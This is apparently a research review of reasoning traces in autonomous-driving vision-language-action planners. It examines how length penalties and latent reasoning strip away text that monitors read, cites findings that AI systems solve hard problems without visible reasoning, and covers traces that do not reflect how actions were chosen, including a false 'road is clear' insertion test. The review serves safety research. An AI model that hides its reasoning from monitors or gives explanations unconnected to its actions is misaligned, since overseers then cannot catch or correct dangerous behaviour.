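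In one of their examples, the car approaches a bus on a dark road. The trace first states that there are no immediate obstacles in the lane. The model then calls the object detector to check the bus, and the detector also finds pedestrians in the car's path. Without that call, the trace would have been readable and up to date, but it would have wrongly reported no immediate obstacles. In another example, the model misses a distant car coming from an intersection when it reasons only in text, and it plans to hold its speed. With an enlarged image of the intersection, it finds the car and slows down.

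Results on an internal test set support the idea that some hazards are missing from the model's initial features. With text-only reasoning, the first action was correct in 45.27% of scenes. This rose to 46.72% with an added instruction to pay close attention to vehicles and traffic lights in the centre of the image, and to 48.81% when the model could enlarge parts of the original image. The encoder shrinks the image before processing it and can lose the colour of a distant traffic light, which an instruction cannot restore.

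But the model looks again only if it first detects a possible problem. Zheng and colleagues found that it chose the mode with the more accurate plan in 68.52% of cases on their own data and 65.30% on nuScenes. In the remaining cases, about a third, it chose the less accurate mode, and it made this error with both modes. The model is also slow, averaging 6.74 seconds per run on a data-centre processor. A car at 50 km/h would travel 94 metres in that time.

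A gate could instead respond to unfamiliar input. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) does this for robots, using a separate estimate of task complexity to trigger reasoning when a situation falls partly outside the training data. Such a check might detect heavy snow even when the snow hides an obstacle. It would be less useful at the crossing, because parked vans are common.

### Difficult is not the same as dangerous

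Gates can also miss dangerous scenes that the model perceives correctly. A pedestrian on an empty, straight road is easy to recognise and plan for, but the car still has to brake. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *CAR-VLA* that earlier adaptive models respond mainly to difficulty and overlook danger. They label each scene separately for complexity, which covers road layout, traffic rules, tight spaces and visibility, and for risk, which covers relative motion, possible conflicts and how soon the car must respond.

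Their model, CAR-VLA, starts with this classification and uses it to choose a mode:

| Scene | Text before the trajectory | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, low risk | Category label only | 1.47 s |
| Complex, low risk | Label and long trace (505 tokens) | 3.47 s |
| High risk, simple or complex | Label and short trace (127 tokens) | 1.99 s |

The short trace lists the main hazard, its urgency, the feasible manoeuvres, the safety limits and the immediate action. Generating it adds about half a second to an answer that otherwise takes 1.47 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that extra time.

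In one test from the company's own recordings, a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. AutoVLA, another model with adaptive reasoning, classified the scene as straightforward and planned without reasoning first. Its trajectory went much too far forward and was on average 9.519 metres from the human driver's. CAR-VLA labelled the scene simple but high-risk, wrote a short reasoning trace and braked, with an average error of 1.289 metres.

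This is a single example that the researchers selected, and it has two possible explanations. AutoVLA may have recognised the pedestrian but still classified the scene as easy, or it may have failed to recognise the pedestrian. We can't tell which from the output because it contains no reasoning trace. Forcing AutoVLA to reason about the same scene could help distinguish the two. If the new trace mentions the pedestrian, a better gate would have helped both the driver and the monitor, but if it doesn't, the model needs better perception.

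CAR-VLA's labels are useful to a monitor even when there is no trace. "Simple, low risk" describes the current scene, so if an independent detector finds a pedestrian in the car's path, the contradiction is a reason to raise an alarm. What the model would do at the van is less clear. Nothing is moving, so the risk would be low. But poor visibility counts towards complexity, so the model should produce a long trace if it takes account of the hidden pavement, and only a label if it doesn't.

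Chen and colleagues don't report how often CAR-VLA labels a high-risk scene as low-risk. In training, the model loses its reward for classification and reasoning, a tenth of the total, whether it makes that mistake or the opposite one. The Arbiter's extra penalty for missed hard scenes is better suited to a monitor.

### When reasoning invents a hazard

Several of these papers found that reasoning in every scene, the obvious fix for missed scenes, makes the driving worse. In an example from Luo and colleagues, the version of AdaThinkDrive that always reasons treats an oncoming car 40 metres away as critical. In its trace, it recommends accelerating and changing to the right lane, and its trajectory leaves the drivable area. AdaThinkDrive skips the reasoning and stays on the road. Reasoning helps in a harder scene, where the model without it misjudges the distance to a car 14 metres ahead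 and plans to travel 24 metres in four seconds. AdaThinkDrive writes a trace about that car and plans to travel 13 metres.

The Arbiter tests show the same pattern in a larger sample. The planner chose the correct action in 77.87% of scenes when it always reasoned and in 80.14% when the Arbiter decided whether it should reason, a difference of about 13 scenes out of 574. Yang and colleagues show an easy scene in which the reasoning trace includes a nonexistent hazard, and the planner responds with needless caution.

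More information can cause the same problem. When Zheng and colleagues forced their model to use tools in a scene where a white car was cutting in, it examined a traffic sign and planned to keep its speed. At another intersection, the model correctly recognised its green light, but then fetched a side view, mistook a red pedestrian signal for its own and planned to stop.

The most dramatic figures come from CF-VLA. When Peng and colleagues forced it to criticise every plan, its best-of-six error rose from 0.765 to 0.932 metres, compared with 0.790 metres with no criticism. In one of their failure cases, the model's initial plan to stay in its lane was sound, but it changed lanes after its criticism described the left lane as less congested. These results probably exaggerate the harm of reasoning in general, because CF-VLA's training examples of criticism come from scenes with faulty plans.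 It has therefore learned to produce a fault after "Thinking:", even when the plan is good.

The benefit of CF-VLA's reasoning also depends on the error measure. Choosing when to reason gave a lower best-of-six error than never reasoning, but a higher average error over all six trajectories (1.56 against 1.49 metres). A car drives only one trajectory, so the average may be more relevant unless something else reliably selects the best one.

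Invented hazards in a reasoning trace can cause false alarms even when they don't affect the car's driving. If the trace reports a pedestrian on an empty crossing and the car correctly holds its speed, the monitor will flag a contradiction. Because most driving is uneventful, even a low rate of invented hazards could cause more alarms than real hazards do.

However, these experiments are evidence against reasoning in every scene, not against reasoning somewhat more often. With a threshold of 0.6, the Arbiter's planner reasoned in more scenes and was just as accurate. When CF-VLA's training included criticism for all scenes, its traces tripled and its error rose by one centimetre. Developers seem to have stopped well short of the point where extra reasoning makes the driving worse, because they also considered time and text length.

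## Length penalties and the pressure to drop the trace

A developer who wants a planner to reason less can reward direct answers in scenes labelled as easy, as Luo and colleagues did. The developer can also penalize reasoning, as ASSCG does for each query, and let the planner learn where reasoning is worth the penalty. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) bases the penalty on length, so a longer trace earns a lower reward.

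### AutoVLA's penalty

AutoVLA is a single model with 3 billion parameters that can answer in two ways. A fast answer is a short fixed phrase followed by ten action tokens, each representing half a second of movement. In a slow answer, the action tokens follow a trace that describes the scene, identifies important objects, predicts what other road users will do and chooses an action. Fast answers took 1.07 seconds on average and slow ones 10.5, so dropping the trace can save a lot of time.

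The model first learns both kinds of answer from examples. In the nuPlan data, 45,600 of the 166,300 training examples (27%) have a trace. A larger model wrote these traces, with the human driver's action as a hint. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then uses the reward

r = r_driving − λ · r_CoT, where r_CoT = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(L − L_tol)))

On NAVSIM, r_driving is the PDMS on its 0-to-1 scale. L is the length of the trace, presumably in tokens, and Zhou and colleagues set λ to 0.3, γ to 0.002 and L_tol to 400. They call L_tol the tolerance, but shorter traces are not free:

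| Trace length | Penalty | Extra cost compared with no trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.093 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.106 | 0.013 |
| 200 | 0.120 | 0.027 |
| 400 | 0.150 | 0.057 |
| 700 | 0.194 | 0.101 |

Each additional 100 tokens costs 0.013 to 0.015, or about one and a half PDMS points on the usual 100-point scale.

This training raised the PDMS from 80.54 to 89.11 and cut the average running time by 66.8%. It applied the driving reward and the length penalty together, so the higher score doesn't show that writing less improves driving.

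Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the model still reasons after this training, but their timings allow a rough estimate. The training cut the average answer time by 66.8%, from 3.95 seconds to about 1.31. If every answer takes either the typical fast time or the typical slow time, the model wrote a trace in about 30% of scenes before the training and 2.5% after. The first figure is close to the 27% of training examples that include a trace, which suggests that this way of estimating is reasonable. If the remaining traces are half as long as before, the second figure rises to about 5%. A monitor that reads the traces would therefore have text for about 2.5% to 5% of scenes, down from nearly a third. Zhou and colleagues show complex scenes in which the model still reasons, but these are selected examples.

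### What a trace has to earn

Let D₁ be the driving score with a trace of length L, and D₀ the score without one. The reward favours the trace only if

D₁ − D₀ > λ · [r_CoT(L) − r_CoT(0)]

Suppose a planner scores 0.95 in a scene with a trace and 0.92 without, and the trace adds 0.05 to the length penalty. The reward with the trace is then 0.90, so training favors the direct answer and the trace disappears, even though the car drives better with it. With AutoVLA's settings, a gain of 0.03 offsets the penalty on about 220 tokens, so the model could keep a short trace in this scene but not a long one.

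Average gains from reasoning are usually well below this penalty. On NAVSIM, a 400-token trace must add 5.7 PDMS points to offset it, but Luo and colleagues' model that always reasons scored only 0.6 points more than their model that never does. For Waymo's dataset of difficult scenes, AutoVLA's driving reward is (2 − average error in metres) / 10. If λ is the same there, a 400-token trace must bring the trajectory 57 centimetres closer to the human driver's. Training with traces reduced the average error by 41 centimetres when the model had only a front camera and no other driving data, but by only about a millimetre when it had more cameras and more data.

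A trace can be worth much more than average in a particular scene, because a collision reduces the PDMS to zero. In these invented cases, the trace again costs an extra 0.05:

| Case | Score without trace | Score with trace | With trace, after penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace makes no difference | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Dropped |
| Trace helps a little | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Dropped |
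| Trace prevents a collision | 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Kept |
| Car collides either way | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | Dropped |

The third row supports length penalties, since the traces that survive are the ones that improve driving. The last row shows the problem for a monitor. If the trace had contained "the crossing is clear, hold speed", a monitor with its own pedestrian detector could have flagged a mismatch. The reward has no term for the trace's usefulness to a monitor, so training removes the trace.

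The parked van is an even worse case. In most recordings nobody steps out from behind it, so slowing down only reduces progress. If a trace about the risk from the hidden pavement makes the car slow down, the planner therefore loses reward for both the slower driving and the length of the trace.

Zhou and colleagues kept λ small so that the driving score would dominate. This protects the trace less in easy scenes, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose four answers all have a driving score of 0.95 and two of them include a trace. If the trace adds a penalty of 0.05, the two direct answers get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. A penalty of 0.001 gives exactly the same advantages. The size of λ affects the advantages only when the driving scores differ.

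In simple driving, a model's sampled answers often seem to score almost the same. Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *NoRD*, sampled eight answers per scene from a model of the same size as AutoVLA. Scores varied little where the model drove well, such as on a straight road at constant speed. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil is in Narrow Policy*, found that eight trajectories from a related model ended only 20 centimetres apart on average. In such scenes, trace length may be the main difference between answers. AutoVLA's training penalises drifting from the original model, which should slow the loss of traces.

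### Writing the same text faster

A planner can run faster without dropping text from its trace. In *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*, Dinh, Khan and Salim (2026) speed up Alpamayo-R1, whose traces are only 15 to 20 tokens long. They observe that most of a trace is routine. After "the car is", for instance, the next word often follows from the car's recent motion, while describing a pedestrian stepping off a kerb requires new information from the image.

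A small "routine reasoner" proposes up to 16 tokens, relying more on the car's recent path and the text so far than a standard draft model would. The full model then checks them in one pass, accepts those before the first one it would not have chosen, and adds its own next token. The cycle then repeats. In a typical trace, the full model accepts about 80% of the first few tokens but only about 50% around verbs such as "slowing" and "yielding", which specify the car's action.

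If the full model always chooses its most likely token, the final text is the same as it would produce alone, so a monitor gets the same trace sooner. Dinh and colleagues calculate a speed-up of roughly 3.5 to 4.4 times from the number of accepted tokens and the time each pass takes. On a data-centre processor that generates 34 tokens a second, a 17-token trace would take about 0.12 seconds instead of 0.5.

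The paper does not test the method on long traces. AutoVLA's reasoning takes more than nine seconds, so even a fourfold speed-up would still leave more than two seconds of reasoning. Short traces make this approach practical but leave less room for reasons.

### Learning from text without writing it

The system in *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) learns to write traces but doesn't need to write any while driving. Its vision-language model feeds a separate action expert, which generates the trajectory. The researchers trained three versions on 3.8 million driving events. The first writes a trace, which its action expert uses. The second, TacitVLA, learns from the same traces, but a mask hides them from the action expert. The third never trains on reasoning.

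Lu and colleagues then tested all three in closed-loop simulation on 441 scenes:

| | Writes a trace first | TacitVLA | No reasoning in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene score | 52.3% | 52.5% | 46.4% |
| Scenes passed | 56.4% | 55.8% | 50.1% |
| At-fault collisions | 5.5% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Left the road | 9.0% | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| Distance per infraction | 1.01 km | 0.87 km | 0.87 km |
| Time to trajectory | 269 ms | 127 ms | 127 ms |

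The scene score supports Lu and colleagues' conclusion that training on reasoning is enough. The safety figures are less clear, because on collisions and distance per infraction TacitVLA is closer to the version that never learned to reason. The difference in at-fault collisions is only about five scenes and could be chance, but it is a reason to repeat the test on more scenes before dropping the trace.

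As tested, TacitVLA produces no text for a monitor to read. It could write a trace while the car carries out the trajectory, which Lu and colleagues suggest for safety-critical uses but leave to future work. Based on the timings above, the text would arrive roughly 0.14 seconds after the trajectory. The trace would not cover the action, because the planner did not use the text to choose it. It might still reveal something about how the planner interpreted the scene, since the text and the trajectory come from the same internal features.

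Some robot tasks give the model a reason to keep writing. In one, a robot has to press a button a set number of times, but the camera image doesn't show how many presses it has made. TacitVLA updates a written list of completed subtasks while the robot moves. It succeeded in 74% of trials, against 8% for the version without reasoning or a list. A monitor can read this list, and later actions depend on it. A driving planner might similarly need to record that a child disappeared behind a van, though Lu and colleagues' driving model has no such memory.

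### Training without reasoning

NoRD, short for "No Reasoning for Driving", uses no reasoning text in training or when driving. Its first version scored a PDMS of only 76.66, which GRPO raised to 77.18. These results made reasoning data seem necessary for good driving.

Rawal and colleagues blame GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In difficult manoeuvres such as sharp turns, some of the model's attempts succeed and others fail, so the rewards vary widely. Dividing by a large standard deviation shrinks the learning signal in these scenes. They switched to Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, and the score rose to 85.62. (The same change would restore the effect of a small length penalty. In the example with four equally good trajectories and a penalty of 0.05, the advantages would be ±0.025 instead of ±1.)

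NoRD is 3.5 points behind AutoVLA on NAVSIM, but on Waymo's dataset it scores 7.709 against AutoVLA's 7.556. The best model in that comparison, Poutine, does reason and scores 7.986. These scores don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in training data and input. On NAVSIM, for example, NoRD uses three camera frames and AutoVLA uses twelve. Rawal and colleagues say their results don't rule out a benefit from reasoning in language.

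### Was the text redundant?

Developers have a reasonable case for dropping traces. If a planner drives equally well without the text, the text may have been redundant, and writing it delays the car's response. TacitVLA saves 142 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about two metres. The lost text may also have been flawed. When people checked 3,000 of the traces written to train AutoVLA, about one in nine contained an error in the important objects, the reasoning or the action.

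An equal driving score without the trace shows only that the planner didn't need the trace to achieve that score. A flight recorder is useful even though it doesn't make an aircraft fly better. If the planner caused the same collision with or without the trace, the score would stay the same even if the trace had been the only warning.

An absent trace also doesn't show that the planner did no reasoning. TacitVLA scores six points higher than the version trained without reasoning, and neither writes anything while driving. What TacitVLA learned from the traces still affects its trajectory, but a monitor that reads text can't detect it. Some developers deliberately build models that reason without text. *Think Less, Act Early* presents a vision-language-action model that reasons through "unobservable latent variables". If such a planner slows down for the van, an engineer needs another kind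 of test to find out why.

General language models can solve difficult problems without visible reasoning. In mathematics tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. It did so without written working, and the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. AISI's own summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. Driving planners are much smaller models with a different task, so these results don't show how far ahead a planner can think without a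 trace, but they do make it unsafe to assume that a model without a trace is merely reacting.

Losing the text may matter less if a monitor can examine the model's internal features. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, gave models hints, such as a leaked answer, and tested whether monitors could tell when a model had relied on one. They compared models that reason in text with models that reason in hidden states. The task and the monitor's access to the model's internals affected detection more than whether the reasoning was written. However, the tasks were mathematics and question answering rather than driving, and a carmaker that buys its planner from a supplier may not have access to the model's internals.

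### What shorter traces do to a monitor

No published study seems to measure how shortening a driving trace affects a monitor. AutoVLA, TacitVLA and NoRD report driving scores and running times, but not how many dangerous trajectories a monitor would catch before and after the text shrinks.

The closest evidence comes from general language models. Anwar and colleagues took models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in some cases because of compression, and trained them to keep as much information as possible about the final output in the reasoning text. This substantially restored monitorability without examples of bad behaviour or feedback from a monitor.

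A driving developer could try something similar by adding a reward for how well a second model can predict the trajectory from the trace. This would reward the trace independently of the driving score. The reward would need careful design, because the planner could earn it by writing out its waypoints, which would predict the trajectory perfectly without giving a reason for it.

The missing measurement would be fairly easy to make. Zhou and colleagues could repeat AutoVLA's reinforcement learning with several values of λ, including zero, and run each version on the same scenes. A monitor would then read whatever traces remain. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, compares general models at different levels of reasoning effort and uses a suitable score. It multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor flags by the share of good cases it leaves alone. For driving, a dangerous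 trajectory without a trace should count as a miss.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, urges developers to consider how their decisions affect monitoring. The choice of λ in AutoVLA is one such decision. If the version with λ at zero drove almost as well and its monitor caught many more dangerous trajectories, the developer would know that the length penalty saved seconds but made dangerous trajectories harder to catch.

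## Whether a trace that exists explains the action

Whether a trace matches the planner's action doesn't show whether it influenced that action, though engineers will naturally read a trace as the reason for what the car did. Suppose the trace recommends slowing down for a van and the car holds 50 km/h. The trace may still have influenced the action, because without it the car might have sped up to 60. Another planner might slow down as its trace recommends, but not because of the trace, since it would have slowed down even if someone had replaced the trace with unrelated text.

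The third and fourth conditions for coverage, influence and description, need separate tests. Editing the trace tests whether it influences the trajectory, and comparing the unedited trace with the trajectory tests whether the trace describes what the planner did. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models, makes a similar distinction and requires both.

### Editing the text

The broadest influence test is in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, from October 2026. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST let four models write their traces, edited the text and had each model plan again. One of the four, ORION, answers three rounds of questions about the scene before it plans. Since a model may react to any change of wording, they also paraphrased each trace and subtracted the paraphrase's effect.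 For scale, they measured how far the trajectory moves when the camera images go blank. These are the average changes in metres:

| Edit | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.005 |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Decision rewritten to be wrong | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
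| Decision negated | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Blank cameras | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION react more to whether there is text than to what it means, while Alpamayo 1.5 reacts to the meaning. Alpamayo-R1, the earlier version, reacts strongly only when the decision is rewritten.

Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because even the most effective edit moves Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory only 19% as much as blanking the cameras does. That is a harsh standard, since a planner without cameras has lost most of the information it needs. The same edit moves the end of the trajectory by 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane.

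Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's trace changed its plan barely more than paraphrasing the trace did, probably because the model's own trace usually agrees with what the images already suggest. A false trace shifts the plan away from what the images suggest. Knowing that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to its text therefore isn't enough for an engineer to conclude that the text affected the plan at the van. To find out, the engineer would have to delete the trace at that planning step and have the model plan again.

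### Left and right

For description, Manalu and colleagues counted how often the trajectory ended on the side, left or right, that the unedited trace had stated:

| Model and recordings | Ended on the stated side | Gap between median "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, nuScenes | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA's recordings | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's recordings | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
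| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's recordings | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

Alpamayo's text predicts which side it takes about as well as chance. AutoVLA's text predicts its steering well, even though changing the text's meaning has little effect on the steering. The text and trajectory probably agree because both follow from the same input, such as the driving instruction.

The Alpamayo figures may well overstate the problem, because the test measures left and right from the car's initial heading and ignores the lane. Yu and colleagues show a trajectory that ends 6.58 metres to the right because the road bends right. Relative to the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, which matches its trace ("nudge left"). A bend easily hides a 1.5-metre move. AutoVLA's seven-metre gap suggests that its traces mostly describe turns, which are much harder to hide.

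The tiny gap between Alpamayo's medians is harder to dismiss, since left and right bends should roughly cancel out. But if bends scatter the endpoints by about ten metres, a median from about 80 scenes is uncertain by more than a metre, which is nearly the size of the nudge.

Some mismatches between trace and trajectory are real. Manalu and colleagues also edited objects out of the camera images and ran the models again from scratch. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's trace changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left, but the trajectory stayed about the same. The new traces consistently left out the removed object, so the text responds to the images. They don't count how often the trajectory failed to follow the trace.

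A different measure gives nearly the reverse result. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) also tested Alpamayo-R1 on NVIDIA's recordings. All trajectories with a "nudge" or "keep lane" trace matched the trace, compared with 69% for slowing down and 62% for stopping. The paper counts a trajectory as a stop only if the car's speed is below 0.5 metres per second at the end of the 6.4-second trajectory. A car braking gently from 50 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes about 7 seconds to stop, so this rule would count some proper stops as mismatches. The paper gives no rule for judging a nudge.

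For sideways moves, the same model scores near chance in one study and has no failed nudges in the other. Much of that difference must come from how the studies measure it. Yu and colleagues' reviewers, who had the video and a bird's-eye view, found a mismatch for 26 of 100 usable Alpamayo 1.5 traces, and that rate is probably closer to the truth.

### Ordering a stop on an empty road

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) tested speed instead of direction in *VLADriveBench*. They replaced the traces of ORION and both Alpamayo models on empty roads in the driving simulator CARLA. As a control, they reinserted each model's own text by the same method, and the trajectory stayed essentially unchanged.

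When the trace contained an instruction to stop for a stationary car, Alpamayo 1.5 shortened the distance it planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.39 metres on average. An instruction to accelerate added 0.08 metres. When the false stop instruction was present at every step, the car was 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. Alpamayo-R1's plan changed in the same direction, but shortened by only 0.07 metres.

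ORION reacted to the text of a trace but not to its meaning. When given a trace containing an instruction to stop for a pedestrian, it drove at 8.2 metres per second instead of 6.5. One of its own traces made it brake, but the same words in random order had the same effect. Repeating the word "depicts" 150 times in each answer reduced the distance it planned to cover in three seconds by 3.7 metres.

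Yet ORION's unedited text agreed with its speed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. The replacement test suggests that the text and trajectory respond separately to the same images, whereas *ORION* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, describes the trajectories as following the reasoning instruction.

Agreement between Alpamayo 1.5's trace and its action fell as low as 13%, at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car. Much of this mismatch is due to timing, because the model brakes early and is already crawling while its trace still calls for slowing down. A buyer who compared only these agreement rates would choose ORION, even though its explanations are less meaningful.

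A trace that influences the action can be dangerous when it is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues put an obstacle in the road and inserted a false statement that the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a car that filled the lane, and without the false statement it stopped every time.

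Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper limit, because Alpamayo was trained on real images and the unfamiliar simulator probably weakens its vision. But a child half hidden by the van would also be hard to see. If the model wrote "the crossing is clear" in that case, the text could keep the car at speed, and a monitor comparing the text with the trajectory would detect no mismatch.

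### How both findings can hold for Alpamayo

The two studies seem to disagree about Alpamayo 1.5, since one calls its reasoning weakly coupled to its driving and the other calls it strongly causal. Much of the conflict disappears because reasoning text can influence a plan without describing it accurately. Shortening a two-second plan by 0.39 metres takes a deceleration of only about 0.2 m/s². The instruction to stop clearly changed the plan, but the plan slows the car gently rather than stopping it.

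A trace can influence a plan without describing it accurately, because influence is measured by comparing two plans for the same scene, and description by comparing one plan with its own text. A trace that reads "nudge left" can shift the plan a metre to the left of where it would otherwise go and still leave the car far to the right of where it started.

The studies also differ in their driving data and in the kind of movement they examined. Manalu and colleagues used real recordings of the kind Alpamayo was built for, and their description test covers only sideways movement. Nguyen and colleagues used a simulator that is familiar to ORION but not to Alpamayo, and they looked only at speed. Nobody seems to have run both tests on the same scenes with a lane-relative measure.

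Both studies find that the trace's meaning matters more in Alpamayo 1.5 than in R1. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, which they say only 1.5 received, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. Nguyen and colleagues report that 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, while Manalu and colleagues describe the two models as differing only in their final training. According to Yu and colleagues, R1's developers describe reinforcement learning for R1 as well, though the public R1 weights may come from an earlier stage of training.

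### Better driving without better reasons

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) examined whether reasoning improves when driving does. The study compared Alpamayo's outputs on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two traces for each sample differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Lateral accuracy improved most reliably where the new trace was better, but the trajectories often improved even where the trace stayed the same or got worse.

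This small sample doesn't directly test influence or description, but it shows why a better driving score is poor evidence for better explanations. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the model chose the action.

Alpamayo-R1's traces seem to be functional. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, ran the model on 1,996 scenes with and without its trace, and the average error was 11.8% lower with it. Manalu and colleagues' results hint that some of this benefit may not depend on the trace's content. Deleting R1's text moved the trajectory by 22 centimetres more than a paraphrase did, but filler of the same length moved it by only 3 centimetres.

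Priyadershi and Frtunikj also added noise, fog and brightness changes to the images. The trajectory moved 5.3 times as far when the trace changed as when it stayed the same. A change in the trace is therefore a useful warning sign, though the disturbed images could have caused both changes. However, some trajectory changes occur without it. When Mayumu and colleagues blurred and partly covered the front camera's images, the trajectory changed but the trace did not in 14% of runs.

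### Rewarding consistency

NVIDIA tried to tie text to action in the training data for *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), where each trace belongs to one explicit driving decision and includes only the factors that motivate it. Several developers also reward agreement between text and action during reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues report that WorkDrive, a planner for roadworks, receives a reward when its sideways meta-actions match the trajectory.

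Foutter and colleagues argue that checking only the action is not enough, because a trace can end in the right manoeuvre for the wrong reasons. Their planner writes a scene description, a justification and a meta-action before its trajectory. A second model, Pinocchio, checks five links: image to description, description to justification, justification to meta-action, and both the meta-action and the justification to the trajectory. They added its scores to the reward and tested the planner on about 20,000 scenes from Germany:

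| Training reward | Trajectory error | All five links consistent | Trajectory fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Trajectory error | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reasoning similar to an expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Trajectory error and Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio raises consistency by 18 percentage points compared with training on trajectory error alone, but increases that error by 15 centimetres. Nearly four traces in ten still fail at least one check. The same Gemini model labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored the final results, so the planner may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini scores highly. Gemini's judgements matched those of the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the link.

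In 66 scenes with artificially added hazards, such as a falling cyclist, the planner's reasoning and trajectory both responded properly in 7.6% (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5.

A planner can also pass all five checks and still compute its trajectory without using the text, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. Consistency rewards target how well the text describes the trajectory. To test whether they also increase the text's influence on the trajectory, we need to edit the text and see whether the trajectory changes.

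### Taking the reasons from a rule-based planner

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes its training text from planners' logged internal state, whereas a person or a language model usually explains a recorded trajectory afterwards. Gao and colleagues ran three rule-based planners in simulation and logged the active safety rules, the candidate manoeuvres, the scores and the final choice. They converted each log into text with four parts (scene, constraint, candidates and decision) and trained a 4-billion-parameter VLA on the text and the trajectory together.

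With three cameras, the average error over three seconds, measured as distance from the rule-based planner's trajectory, fell from 0.47 metres without reasoning to 0.26 with detailed reasoning. A short version of the reasoning text reached 0.28, so a developer could get most of the benefit without long traces. All the tests took place in simulation.

In the training data, the text gives the cause of the trajectory because a single program run produces both. The trained VLA only imitates these pairs, so its own text need not determine its trajectory. Gao and colleagues' phrase "by construction" therefore applies to the data rather than to the model.

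The reasons are also limited to what the rules cover. The three planners work with leading vehicles, gaps, lane changes and safety checks on candidate paths. If none of their rules deals with pavement hidden from view, the logged explanation for passing the van at full speed will be accurate but won't mention the van.

### Turning the trace up or down

Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, adjust influence directly. Alpamayo 1.5 starts from random noise and refines it into a trajectory in ten steps. Their method, CoC-CFG, calculates each step twice, once with the trace and once without, and combines the results:

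v = v_without + w × (v_with − v_without)

With w = 0 the trace has no effect, w = 1 gives the original model, and w = 2 doubles the trace's pull. Small networks choose w at every step, after training on how each choice affected the finished plan. Seo and Joa drove 300 simulated scenes once with each setting:

| Weight w | Scenes passed | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no trace) | 243 | 21 |
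| 0.5 | 254 | 10 |
| 1 (original model) | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step | 262 | 7 |

The trace helps, but sometimes only partly. With one run per scene, the difference between 252 and 254 is not meaningful, and a repeat would help confirm even the gain to 262.

Changing w does not correct a wrong trace, and it can make the log more misleading, because the text remains readable when its weight is close to zero. A developer should therefore log w, as with AdaDrive's guidance weight. The difference between v_with and v_without would be more informative, because it measures how much the trace changed the plan. If the difference stays near zero at all ten steps, the car would have driven almost the same way without the text. Seo and Joa already compute both values, so logging the difference would add almost no overhead.

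### Planners that skip, and planners in pairs

Most of these results come from models that write a trace for every plan. AutoVLA can skip the trace, but an editing test requires one to edit, so the AutoVLA results apply only to plans that had a trace.

Deleting AutoVLA's reasoning trace changed its trajectory more than any change to the trace's meaning did. Skipping a trace is not quite the same as deleting one, because AutoVLA was trained on a fixed phrase for its direct answers. Even so, two similar plans, one with a trace and one without, may differ for reasons that the trace doesn't contain.

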